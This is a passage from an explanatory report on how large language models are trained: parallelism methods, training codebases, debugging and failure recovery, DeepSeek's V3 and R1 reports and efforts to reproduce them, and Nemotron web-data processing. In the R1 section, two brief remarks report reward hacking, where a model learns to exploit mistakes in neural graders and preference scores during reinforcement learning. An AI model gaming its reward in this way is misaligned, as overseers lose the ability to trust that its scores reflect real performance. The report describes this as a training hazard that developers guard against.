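The master copy is needed because a single update can be thousands of times smaller than the parameter it changes, and would be lost to rounding if the parameter were stored only in 16 bits.

*ZeRO* (2019), which derives this total, uses GPT-2 as an example. The model's 1.5 billion parameters take up only 3 gigabytes in 16-bit form, but engineers could not train it with standard software on a 32-gigabyte chip. A 70B model needs 70 × 10⁹ × 16 bytes, or about 1.1 terabytes. That would fill 14 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each, leaving no room for activations, the intermediate results that a chip stores while making a prediction and reuses when it works backward from the error.

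### Splitting the batch

In data parallelism, every chip holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The chips then average their gradients in an operation called an all-reduce, so every copy makes the same adjustment. With N chips, each one sends and receives 2 × (N − 1)/N times the size of the gradients, according to *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026). For a 70B model with 140 gigabytes of gradients, this is nearly 280 gigabytes per chip at every step, whether there are a hundred chips or a thousand.

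With plain data parallelism, every chip stores the full 1.1 terabytes. ZeRO (Zero Redundancy Optimizer) reduces this by splitting the data among the chips, and engineers can choose how much of it to split. The 16-byte rule gives the following figures for a 70B model on 64 chips.

| Method | What every chip still stores in full | Memory per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Plain data parallelism | Everything | 1,120 GB |
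| ZeRO stage 1 | Parameters and gradients | 293 GB |
| ZeRO stage 2 | Parameters | 155 GB |
| ZeRO stage 3 | Nothing | 17.5 GB |

Only stage 3 fits on an H100. PyTorch, the most widely used programming library for AI, has its own version called fully sharded data parallel (FSDP).

*Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) notes that stage 1 adds no communication. An all-reduce already has two halves. In the first, each chip receives the summed gradients for its share of the parameters. In the second, the chips pass these sums around until every chip has all of them. Under stage 1, each chip updates its share of the parameters between the two halves, and the chips then pass around the new parameters instead of the gradients.

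Stage 3 adds communication. A chip has to collect each layer's parameters from the other chips just before using them, discard them to free memory, and collect them again for the backward pass. Each step therefore needs three transfers of 140 gigabytes, compared with two for plain data parallelism.

Chips can fetch the next layer while they work on the current one, so the transfers add little time as long as the arithmetic takes longer. But if a team adds chips and keeps the batch the same size, each chip has fewer tokens to process and just as many parameters to fetch. Enlarging the batch helps, but Foreman (2026) warns in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a course at Argonne National Laboratory, that beyond a critical batch size extra chips hardly shorten training and can make it unstable. Teams with thousands of chips therefore also split up the model.

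### Splitting the model

Tensor parallelism splits the weight matrices inside a layer across chips. With eight chips, each one multiplies by an eighth of the matrix, and the chips sum their partial results in an operation called an all-reduce before continuing. The standard scheme needs two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass.

If eight chips train a 70B model with 80 layers on a passage of 8,192 tokens, and each token's activations consist of 8,192 numbers, the chips must complete 320 all-reduces of 134 megabytes each. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) gives peak speeds for the hardware that Marin used for its 535B model. NVLink, Nvidia's short-range connection, carries 900 gigabytes per second in each direction per chip, while InfiniBand, the network between racks, carries 50. At those speeds, the all-reduces would take under a tenth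 of a second over NVLink and about 1.5 seconds over InfiniBand. The arithmetic would take about 1.1 seconds at 400 trillion operations per second per chip, a plausible speed for an H100.

A chip also needs the combined result before it can continue, so it can't easily do other work while it waits. Engineers therefore keep tensor parallelism inside one server, where NVLink usually connects eight chips. In Marin's newer machines, NVLink connects a whole rack of up to 72 chips, so tensor-parallel groups can be larger.

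Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a block of consecutive layers, called a stage. Each stage passes its activations to the next, and gradients travel back. For the same passage, neighbouring stages make one 134-megabyte transfer in each direction, which InfiniBand can handle easily. However, some chips sit idle, because later stages must wait for the first results to reach them, and earlier stages finish before later ones.

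To reduce the idle time, engineers cut the batch into microbatches and send them through one after another. Suppose there are p stages and m microbatches, and each stage takes one unit of time per microbatch. The last microbatch enters the first stage after m − 1 units and needs p more to get through, so the whole batch takes m + p − 1 units. Each stage works for only m of them. The share of time lost is

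(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

The backward pass takes longer but follows the same pattern, so the share stays the same. With 8 stages and 32 microbatches, the loss is 7/39, or 18 percent. With 128 microbatches it falls to about 5 percent, but a batch that large may exceed the critical size.

Context parallelism splits very long texts across chips. Each token still has to be compared with earlier tokens, including those on other chips, so the chips exchange keys and values, the numbers that each layer computes for a token so that later tokens can refer to it.

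Expert parallelism is for mixture-of-experts models. Most of the parameters in such a model belong to experts, which are separate blocks within a layer. A small component called the router picks a few experts for each token. Marin's 535B model has 384 experts per layer and uses eight of them for each token, plus two that process every token. Under FSDP, each chip would have to collect the weights of all 384, so expert parallelism keeps the experts' weights in place and sends the tokens to them instead.

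By Wojdyla's figures, each chip in one configuration handles 65,536 tokens at a time and sends each token to eight experts as 3,072 two-byte numbers. That is about 3.2 gigabytes per layer, and returning the results takes as much again. Collecting the weights of one layer's experts instead would take more than 20 gigabytes. Marin had planned a 360B model using FSDP alone, the largest that would fit in one rack. Expert parallelism allowed a model about 50 percent larger with about the same number of active parameters.

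Routers do not spread tokens evenly, so some destinations received more than the fixed amount of space Marin's software reserved for each. The software dropped the overflow, which was 3.4 percent of token-to-expert assignments. The chips achieved 21.5 percent of their theoretical peak speed.

Large projects combine these methods. A team with 1,024 chips might use tensor parallelism across 8 chips, pipeline parallelism across 4 stages and data parallelism across 32 copies (8 × 4 × 32 = 1,024). A newcomer would once have needed an experienced colleague to advise on which methods to use, but Foreman recommends starting with data parallelism and adding ZeRO, tensor parallelism and pipeline parallelism, in that order, only when memory requires it.

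### The main codebases

| Codebase | Maker | What it is known for | Some users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | Combining tensor, pipeline and data parallelism | Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI), Nemotron (Nvidia) |
| DeepSpeed | Microsoft | ZeRO | BLOOM, GLM (Zhipu AI) |
| TorchTitan | PyTorch team | The main methods in a small amount of code | Nous Research, Argonne |
| MaxText | Google | Training on Google's own chips | A rerun of Olmo 3 7B |
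| Levanter | Stanford | Training on several kinds of chips | Marin's 32B model |
| Olmo-core 3 | Ai2 | Large mixture-of-experts models | Ai2's next Olmo models |

Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed have long been used in large projects, but Hugging Face rates both as hard for beginners to use. Each has more than 90,000 lines of core code, compared with about 7,000 for TorchTitan. Users who want to change something can read TorchTitan much faster, although Hugging Face thinks they still need to understand parallelism. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, built its internal training software from a copy of TorchTitan.

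MaxText and Levanter use JAX, Google's library for numerical computing. A JAX programmer can specify how to divide each array among the chips, and the compiler inserts most of the communication between them. This makes it easier to try a new arrangement, though the programmer still has to find one that runs fast.

DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3, released two components of its training software in February 2025 but not the whole system. DeepEP is a library for sending tokens to experts and collecting the results. DualPipe is a pipeline schedule that feeds microbatches in from both ends and handles communication for one microbatch while computing another. This reduces idle time, but each chip must store the parameters of two stages. Another team can reuse both ideas but must fit them into its own software.

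Ai2 rewrote its training software as OLMo-core to support larger models, according to *OLMo 2 32B*, the announcement of an earlier model. The code includes scripts for training particular models. Ai2's *OLMo-core* documentation before version 3 lists the expected speed of each script, such as 10,000 tokens per second per H100 for a 7B model, so someone who gets half that speed on the same hardware knows that something is wrong.

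Ai2 released Olmo-core 3 on 1 October 2026. Wiggers (2026), in *Introducing Olmo-core 3*, presents it as a system for training mixture-of-experts models with up to trillions of parameters. In a preliminary test on eight Nvidia B300s, a 47B model trained at 52,000 tokens per second per chip, 2.7 times the previous 19,400. AI Founders' *Ai2's "Trillion-Parameter" MoE Stack Never Trained a Trillion-Parameter Model* (2026) points out that the baseline was Ai2's own earlier code. That code used an FSDP-style method that collected the experts' weights again for each small batch, so most of the gain came from switching to expert parallelism. Some news coverage wrongly described the result as a speedup over Nvidia's Megatron software, which Ai2 had not tested.

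AI Founders also objects to headlines about a model with 1.2 trillion parameters, 58 billion of them active. The objection is correct, because Ai2 had not trained a model of that size. It ran this configuration on 512 B300s with a router that chose experts at random, and said it was measuring the system's speed, not a model's quality. The test did show that the software can fit such a model on 512 chips and run it at up to 858 trillion operations per second per chip. But random routing spreads tokens evenly among the experts, which a real router may not do, so actual training could be slower.

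Ai2 increased the number of experts from 8 to 128 and the total parameters from 4.6 billion to 47 billion while losing less than 5 percent of the speed, which may be a more useful result for small teams.

### Fitting the code to new hardware

Nous Research, an American company that releases open models, spent about a month fitting DeepEP into its modified version of TorchTitan. Its *Field Notes on Scaling MoE Expert Parallelism with DeepEP* describes the work still needed after downloading the code.

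The engineers' first problem was that throughput fell from 6,599 to 4,624 tokens per second when they spread the experts over four chips instead of two. DeepEP's default settings gave only 24 of each chip's processing units to communication, far too few for Nous's new B200s. The tuning program meant to find a better number crashed whenever the engineers tried to change the number, because it reused stored data based on the old one. After they fixed the program and settled on 128 units, the time to send tokens to experts fell from 280 to 122 microseconds.

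A second bottleneck was outside the AI chips. Two operations took up more than half of each training step, mostly because the CPU was slow to issue instructions. When the engineers temporarily removed one line of code, throughput rose by 30 percent.

Then the gradients became very uneven. The router's weights were all zero, so every expert received the same score and the software chose the first eight. Those experts were all on one chip, which received every token. A week later, the engineers found that a PyTorch function produced meaningless gradients for any expert that received no tokens. TorchTitan already had a workaround, but Nous also needed one for its DeepEP version.

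Further improvements brought the speed to 15,057 tokens per second per chip on a 30B model, 2 percent above what Nous had measured in late November. Speed per chip fell only about 6 percent when the engineers went from 8 chips to 128. Nous published its changes, so others with B200s can skip much of this work, but someone with a newer chip would probably have to repeat part of it.

Argonne trains its AuroraGPT models on Aurora, a supercomputer with Intel chips, while most training software assumes Nvidia's. Foreman, Nichols and colleagues (2026), in *Production Pre-Training at Scale*, explain that the team began with Megatron-DeepSpeed, a combination of the two older codebases, because nothing else worked on Intel chips at the necessary scale. By early 2026 TorchTitan also worked at that scale, and the team switched to it because it was easier to extend and better maintained. At the same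 number of tokens, the 2B model's loss differed by only about 0.02 between the old and new software.

But TorchTitan changes quickly, so the team has to keep merging those changes into its own Intel version, which it did 46 times in seven weeks. After each merge, the team trains for 50 steps and checks that the loss, the size of the gradients and the peak memory use exactly match an earlier run. Foreman and colleagues call this maintenance the "fork tax".

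### Bugs that do not stop the run

Hugging Face lost more time to a bug that let training continue than to crashes, which are easier to trace. The company was training SmolLM3, its 3B model, on 384 H100s. After about a trillion tokens, the loss was still falling normally, but test scores were lower than those of the company's older 1.7B model at the same point. SmolLM3 should have scored higher because it was larger and had better data.

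The team had tested its changes to the design and data, so it suspected tensor parallelism, which the older model had not needed. It trained a 1.7B model with and without tensor parallelism, and the version with it did worse. Both chips in each pair had used the same random seed, the number that determines which random values a program generates. As a result, the two halves of the model's weight tables started out correlated instead of independent. The team fixed this by adding each chip's position in the pair to the seed, within a day of noticing the low scores, but it had to start the training again.

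The restart and related debugging took 46,080 chip-hours, or about $92,000 at $2 an hour. Small experiments took another 115,200, compared with 276,480 for the final run. Hugging Face had written much of the software itself and had trained several models before, but earlier tests of the 3B model with tensor parallelism had shown nothing suspicious. The team noticed the problem only because it had kept checkpoints of the older model for comparison.

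AuroraGPT had a similar problem with the master copies described earlier, which one configuration stored in 16 bits instead of 32. The parameters that scale the numbers passing through each layer start at exactly 1.0. Near that value, bfloat16 can represent changes of about 0.008, but the typical adjustment was 0.000016. Every adjustment rounded to zero, and these parameters stayed at 1.0 for more than 17,000 steps. Most other parameters start much closer to zero, where bfloat16 can represent smaller changes, so training still changed them and the loss curve looked reasonable. But the model's score on a set of school science questions stayed at chance. With 32-bit master copies, a 20B model's score on these questions rose from 27 to 44 percent within 800 steps.

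A bug can also make a model look better than it is. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran et al., 2026) describes how Google engineers repeated Ai2's 7B pretraining run of about 5.9 trillion tokens on Google's own chips. At one stage their version seemed to beat the original, but tests on text the model had not trained on showed that a data-loading fault had caused it to memorize text. After the fix, Google's run matched Ai2's loss curve over the full length of pretraining.

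This is a successful reproduction in the strictest sense, with different software and hardware. It is not quite an outsider's work, since the listed authors include Ai2's team and Google started from Ai2's initial weights. A shorter run from Google's own random weights also followed Ai2's curve closely, which suggests that the result did not depend on Ai2's weights. The Google engineers could check their work against Ai2's public logs and checkpoints, much as Hugging Face used its older model for comparison.

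Comparison helps less when a team tries a size it has never trained. Argonne's software trained a 2B model on trillions of tokens. It could also distribute an 80B model over the chips, but Argonne's settings for smaller models did not work at that size, and the first attempts failed almost immediately. The team tried three optimizers, and the calculations broke down after 5, 9 and 14 steps. Foreman blames a combination of 16-bit arithmetic and the width of the model, and recommends raising the learning rate more slowly and capping the gradients. In August 2026 Argonne still listed the 80B run as having failed at step 14.

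### Keeping a long run alive

Large runs also have to recover from frequent hardware failures. In 2024, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours. Foreman and colleagues add that automatic systems handled 99 percent of the recoveries. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 1,024 H100s would stop about once every two days, which a small team could manage by hand. At Meta's scale, restarting the run by hand every time would waste a large share of the computing time.

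Public software now does much of the work of recovering from failures. Argonne reserves 522 servers for a job that needs 512. When the job fails, its software looks for the faulty server in the error log, swaps in a spare and restarts from the last checkpoint. Some failures leave no error message, so a separate program stops the job if it produces no output for a set time. In May 2026, a run stopped producing output after step 37, and the program ended it after 30 minutes. Nothing in the log showed which server was at fault, so the software automatically replaced the first one in the job and restarted the run.

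Saving a 232-gigabyte checkpoint of Argonne's 20B model paused training for about 24 seconds. Saving in the background cut this to about 5 seconds, but the first version let too many servers write at once, which blocked the training traffic and crashed the job. Argonne's public code now limits how many can write at once. Hugging Face's shared file system began removing parts of the 24-terabyte dataset during the run, so Hugging Face copied the data to every server and kept a spare server with the data already loaded.

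Outsiders can now download software that does much of the work Meta's engineers did by hand when they trained OPT-175B, but almost nobody outside the largest companies can practise training on 16,000 chips.

### Which skills have become common

Foreman and colleagues expect other teams to be able to use their exact comparison after each software change, their regular tests of the model and their automatic replacement of servers. They say each team must work out for itself how to divide work between FSDP and expert parallelism, how to tune communication and which operations to compile together, because these depend on the model, the hardware and the software version.

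Public code has made it fairly easy to apply the standard parallelism methods to a model of a familiar design and size on well-supported chips. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough computing power could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, which had 529 contributors. That estimate is an experienced team's guess and covers only pretraining. Google, Argonne, Hugging Face and Nous all had specialists, so their results do not show that a beginner could do the same.

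Adapting the software to a new chip and making a large mixture-of-experts model run fast remain much rarer skills. A team without them can often pay for more computing instead. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that Marin used only about a fifth of its chips' theoretical speed and changed its expert-parallel method during the run, but still finished pretraining the 535B model on 18 trillion tokens in November 2026. An inspector who watched only the few engineers able to write the fastest training software could therefore miss a team that was willing to train slowly.

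Money helps less when a model is learning the wrong thing without obvious signs, or when it breaks down at a new size. Someone has to suspect a fault and think of an experiment that would reveal it. Public code contains the fixes for faults that earlier teams found, and public logs make new faults easier to notice. But a capable team with working software can still get stuck, as Argonne's did in its failed 80B runs.

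## DeepSeek's V3 and R1 reports and the attempts to reproduce them

DeepSeek's reports on V3 and R1 are probably the best-known detailed accounts of how a company trained an open-weight model. The company released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024 and R1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, a month later. Anyone can download the weights of both models, but DeepSeek did not release the training data or most of the training code, so people who wanted to repeat the work had to start from the reports.

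### What the V3 report explains

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training compute is usually estimated as 6 × active parameters × training tokens, which for V3 is 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly ten times GPT-3's total.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives exact settings for the model and its training, including the number and width of the layers and the batch size and learning rate at every point in the run. It describes the training data in less than a page. DeepSeek used a larger share of mathematics and code than for its previous model, covered more languages and removed more redundant text. It also rearranged about a tenth of the documents so that the model had to fill in a missing middle. The report does not name the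 data sources or give their proportions, whereas OpenAI had published the proportions for GPT-3.

### Training with 8-bit numbers

DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones for most matrix multiplications, which in theory doubles their speed. The 8-bit format can represent only steps of 0.125 between 1 and 2, and its largest value is 448.

Software therefore multiplies the numbers by a scale factor before converting them, so that the largest one just fits. The standard practice was to use one factor for a whole table of numbers. A single very large value then makes the factor small for all the others, and many of them lose precision or round to zero. DeepSeek computed a separate factor for every 128 activations and for every 128-by-128 block of weights, so an outlier could affect only the numbers in its own group.

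DeepSeek also found that its chips lost precision when multiplying matrices in 8-bit mode. Multiplying two matrices means adding up thousands of products, and the chips kept only about 14 bits of the running total. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2 percent. DeepSeek's code therefore added the partial total to a separate 32-bit total after every 128 products.

DeepSeek left the most sensitive parts of the model, including the router and the attention calculations, in 16 or 32 bits. It stored Adam's two running averages in 16 bits but kept the master copies of the parameters in 32 bits, which avoids the fault that froze some of AuroraGPT's parameters. On two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss with 16-bit arithmetic.

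This part of the report would have saved other engineers a lot of time. Otherwise, someone whose 8-bit training run went wrong might have spent weeks checking the scale factors without suspecting that the chip was adding numbers inaccurately.

### Balancing the experts

In most of V3's layers, the router scores 256 experts for each token and picks the eight with the highest scores. To keep the router from overloading a few experts, developers usually add a penalty for uneven loads to the training error. Reducing this penalty makes the model somewhat less accurate at predicting text.

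DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when it chooses experts. After every training step, the software lowers each overloaded expert's bias by 0.001 and raises each underloaded expert's bias by the same amount.

Suppose the router is choosing between two experts for a token's last place. Expert A scores 0.62 and is overloaded, while expert B scores 0.60 and is underloaded. If the scores stay the same, after 11 steps the totals of score plus bias are 0.609 for A and 0.611 for B, so the router picks B. The bias affects only this selection, so the layer still weights B's output by the original score of 0.60 when it combines the experts' outputs.

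DeepSeek froze the biases for the last 500 billion tokens and kept a tiny penalty against extreme imbalance within a single text. V3 processed every token it sent to an expert, whereas Marin's software had to drop some.

### What the $5.6 million covers

Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Pretraining took 2.664 million of these hours, extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. With 2,048 chips, pretraining lasted about 54 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the total cost comes to $5.576 million.

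That price covers only the final run. DeepSeek states that it excludes earlier research and experiments on the design, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries, since it is chip-hours multiplied by a rental price. In post-training, DeepSeek used outputs from an R1-series model to help teach V3 to reason, and the 5,000 hours presumably exclude the training of that model.

Cottier estimated that all computing for GPT-3 and OPT-175B, including trials, cost about four times as much as the final run. At the same ratio, V3's computing would have cost a little over $20 million, but DeepSeek may have run proportionally more or fewer experiments.

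An outsider could skip some of that research but would find it hard to match the 2.788 million hours. DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own training software, including DualPipe and code that used only 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to move tokens between machines. A team with ordinary software would probably need more chip-hours for the same run.

DeepSeek also reports that the loss never rose beyond recovery and that its engineers never had to return to an earlier checkpoint, which Meta's engineers did repeatedly while training OPT-175B. This claim is only about the loss in the final run, so it does not rule out hardware failures or problems in earlier runs. Unlike Meta's logbook, which records many failed attempts, the V3 report mostly describes settings that worked. One exception is an appendix about training that became unstable when DeepSeek grouped activations into square blocks,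 the same way it grouped weights.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek began with an experiment called R1-Zero, which applied reinforcement learning to V3's base model without first training it on worked examples. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model received problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and had to mark off its reasoning from its final answer. A program compared the answer with the known result or ran the model's code on test cases. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for following the format. It did not use another neural network to grade the answers to these problems, because a model can learn to exploit such a network's mistakes.

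The training method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, 16 in this case. Training makes the better answers in the group more likely and the worse ones less likely. How strongly it does so depends on each answer's advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25, so the correct answer scores 0.75 above it and each wrong answer scores 0.25 below. The standard deviation is √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4), or about 0.433. The correct answer's advantage is therefore 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer's is about −0.58.

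PPO, the older method, trains a second model to estimate how well an answer should score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation. But if the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

This short formula leaves open how to compute the standard deviation. For four numbers, some software divides by 3 instead of 4, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5 and advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. With 16 answers the two versions differ by only about 3 percent, so the choice hardly matters, but readers can't always tell which of a formula's unstated details are harmless.

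GRPO also limits how far the model can change at once. Clipping removes the incentive to change a probability once it has moved by more than a set proportion, and a separate penalty grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself.

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over 10,400 training steps. Its answers grew longer, and both length and score jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. However, the answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

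To train R1 itself, DeepSeek started with a few thousand readable worked examples. It then ran reinforcement learning with an added reward for sticking to one language, which slightly lowered performance. Next, it trained the model on a larger set of examples, about 800,000 according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), that combined the best of the model's own answers with material for other tasks, such as writing. A second round of reinforcement learning added neural networks that scored helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used the preference scores only in the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit them with longer training.

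### Repairing GRPO

DeepSeek had also tried its R1-Zero method on Qwen2.5-32B, a much smaller open-weight model from Alibaba, and reported a score of 47 on AIME 2024. A team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong tried to match this result but reached only 30 with plain GRPO. In *DAPO* (2025), published less than two months after R1, they cite seven other works on similar difficulties and suggest that DeepSeek's paper left out critical details.

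The team then found four techniques that raised the score to 50. The table lists five additions because one technique, the treatment of overlong answers, has two parts.

| Change, in the order the team added it | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Penalize excessive length gradually | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 |
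| Replace questions with all right or all wrong answers | 50 |

The first repair dealt with answers cut off at the length limit. The software had penalized them even when the reasoning was sound, which gave the model a confusing signal. Ignoring these answers made training steadier. The team later added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows until the limit of 20,480. An answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway between the two, loses half a point.

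The team found that some groups of answers had become nearly identical. With the usual clipping limit of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping takes effect, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. Unlikely tokens therefore stay rare while likely ones easily become dominant. The team raised the upper limit to 28 percent and left the lower one at 20, which kept the model from settling on one way of answering too early.

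Plain GRPO averages the loss over the tokens within each answer and then over the answers, so each token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. As a result, the model learned too little from good long reasoning and was not penalized enough for long stretches of gibberish. The team instead weighted all tokens equally. This added only one point, but they kept the change because it made training more stable.

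The largest gain came from replacing questions that GRPO cannot learn from. As the model improved, it answered more questions correctly on every attempt, so each batch contained fewer useful questions. The team had the software keep sampling until it had filled the batch with questions that the model answered correctly some but not all of the time.

The improvement from 30 to 50 is large, but the table does not show how much each technique would add by itself or in a different order. The lead over DeepSeek is small, since three percentage points is about one of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, although the team averaged its scores over 32 attempts. The team used half as many training steps as DeepSeek, but each step may have involved generating more answers.

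An expanded version of the R1 paper now gives many of the settings, including the learning rate, the clipping limit and the strength of the drift penalty. DeepSeek set the clipping limit for R1's first round of reinforcement learning at 10, which allows a probability to grow elevenfold, and warns that a low value can degrade performance. The usual limit is 0.2. R1 was also allowed much longer answers. If DeepSeek used similar settings on Qwen2.5-32B, it may never have had two of the problems that the DAPO team had to fix. Some of the team's work would then have been finding settings that DeepSeek could have published.

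Copying the limit of 10 would still have required some care, because it means something quite different in the R1 paper's formula than in the DAPO team's. The R1 formula compares the probabilities of whole answers, while the DAPO version compares them token by token.

DeepSeek's score of 47 helped the team even without the settings, because it showed that 30 was not the best the method could do. The Glasgow physicists had a similar advantage when they measured sapphire. The DAPO team found the causes by tracking the variety and length of the model's answers during training, and *DAPO* mentions no help from DeepSeek. But ByteDance is a very large technology company, so its success does not show that a small group could have done the same.

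The DAPO team published its code and 17,000 mathematics questions. It rewrote the questions so that every answer was a whole number, because a simple program can misread a fraction or a square root and reward the wrong answer. Other groups can now start from a system that works on a 32B model. The team did not try to train a model as large as R1, or to reproduce the later training stages that made R1 useful for more than hard problems.

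### When a published method causes trouble

Arcee AI, an American company, used DeepSeek's bias method for balancing experts when it trained three Trinity models with Prime Intellect and DatologyAI. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) report in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* that the method, with a small adjustment to keep the average bias at zero, worked for the 6B and 26B models. But the router became unstable in the first runs of Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active.

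The team suspected that the fixed size of the bias steps was the cause. If the right bias for an expert is 0.0104 and every step is 0.001, the bias can only jump back and forth around that value. Every expert's bias keeps moving like this, and the combined disturbance grows with the number of experts.

The new rule makes the step depend on how far an expert's load is from the average:

step = 0.0005 × tanh(2 × (average load − expert's load) / average load)

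The tanh function is close to its input for small numbers and levels off at 1 and −1 for large positive and negative ones. If the average load is 1,000 tokens, an expert with 1,010 gets a step of about −0.00001, and one with 2,000 gets about −0.00048. DeepSeek's rule would move both by −0.001. The team had also tried steps that grew without a limit, which balanced the experts quickly at first but made training unstable later. The new rule also averages each step with earlier ones to smooth out random changes in load.

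Trinity Large then trained on 17 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Sirovatka and colleagues describe the new rule as only one of the measures they took to stabilize the run, so the run's success doesn't prove that the fixed steps had caused the trouble. DeepSeek still uses fixed steps of 0.001 in a model with 384 experts per layer, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports no instability over 45 trillion tokens. Fixed steps can evidently work at large scale, so the trouble may have come from combining them with something else in Arcee's design. The V3 report gave the complete rule but didn't list the conditions it needed.

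Trinity's designers had mixed results with other published methods too. They copied part of V3's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, without trouble. A published rule for splitting long numbers worked until they ran it on documents with very long strings of digits, and some of those documents took minutes to process. The team confirmed that another tokenizer method shortened English text by about 29 percent, but could not reproduce the claimed improvement in model performance.

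### What DeepSeek's newer reports disclose

DeepSeek has continued to publish long reports. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two models. The larger, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. V4.1-Flash followed in September 2026, with 552 billion parameters in its main network. It uses 8 billion of these per token to read a prompt and 16 billion to write an answer. Another 196 billion parameters act as a lookup table for short sequences of tokens.

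The V4.1-Flash report is about as exact as the V3 report on design and settings. It includes the full learning rate schedule and pseudocode for a new way of updating the largest tables of parameters. The V3 report gives the chip-hours in its abstract and the cost in its introduction, but the abstracts and introductions of the V4 and V4.1-Flash reports give neither figure.

DeepSeek now writes more about its data. For V4.1-Flash, it removed machine-written text that mostly repeated existing information, asked subject experts to help define quality, and used seven text tokens for every token of mixed text and images. It also filtered images by how well their captions matched them, but did not publish the cutoff. These details are enough to understand the approach but not to rebuild the dataset.

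This matters more than it did for V3, because the report describes "no algorithmic innovation" in post-training and attributes the substantive changes to the data: automatically generated tasks, simulated environments for the model to work in, and more of both. An outsider may therefore know the whole training method and still lack the data that made the new model better.

DeepSeek released the V4.1-Flash weights under the MIT license, which allows almost any use. Outsiders can build on them without repeating the pretraining. For example, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of all the V4 models' parameters on Huawei's Ascend chips. This takes skill with a very large model, but it does not reproduce V4.

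Developers can adopt each other's individual methods more easily than they can reproduce whole models. For most of its weights, DeepSeek replaced Adam with Muon, an optimizer from outside the company, and set the size of Muon's updates close to a value that Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, had published. DeepSeek also found that Muon works better when it treats each part of the attention calculation separately, and cites the reports on GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two other Chinese models, for the same finding.

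An outsider trying to rebuild one of these models might also see it replaced before pretraining finished. By the usual formula, V4-Pro needed about three times as much computation as V3. At V3's training speed, 2,048 H800s would take more than five months to pretrain it. DeepSeek's release list dates the V4 preview to 24 April 2026. Less than five months later, on 10 September, DeepSeek (2026) announced that it was phasing out V4-Pro because the smaller V4.1-Flash was better.

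## Nemotron and other published training data

DeepSeek's reports explain its methods much better than its data, but outsiders can now download trillions of tokens of prepared training text from other organizations. Nvidia has published both such text and detailed accounts of how to make it.

### From web pages to training text

Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, the public web archive that also supplied most of GPT-3's data. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) explains how Nvidia turned 99 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2024 into an English dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens.

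The first step is to extract the text of each page without the menus, advertising and code. From the same 13 snapshots, with the same filters, the extraction program jusText yielded 104 billion tokens of high-quality text, while another, Trafilatura, yielded 80 billion. Language-detection software then discards pages that are not in English.

The next step is to remove duplicates. Exact copies are easy to find, but many pages are near duplicates, such as the same news story on two sites. The usual method computes a short fingerprint from each page's phrases and compares only pages whose fingerprints partly match. Nvidia searched the whole collection for near duplicates. Two earlier public datasets, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, were searched only within separate portions, and about 80 percent of their text consists of near duplicates.

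Developers usually also apply hand-written rules, for example to discard pages with too many symbols. Nvidia found that such rules removed 18 percent of its high-quality text. It trained 8B models to measure the effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The score was 54.1 with the rules applied to every page, 55.5 with no rules, and 57.5 with the rules applied only to lower-quality pages.

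To judge quality, Nvidia had two large language models grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Grading billions of pages would cost too much, so it trained two small programs, called classifiers, to predict the grades. It added a third from DCLM, which gives high scores to text resembling answers to instructions or popular posts on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Nvidia used each classifier to rank all the pages and split them into 20 equal groups, numbered 0 to 19. A page's final score was the highest of its three group numbers.

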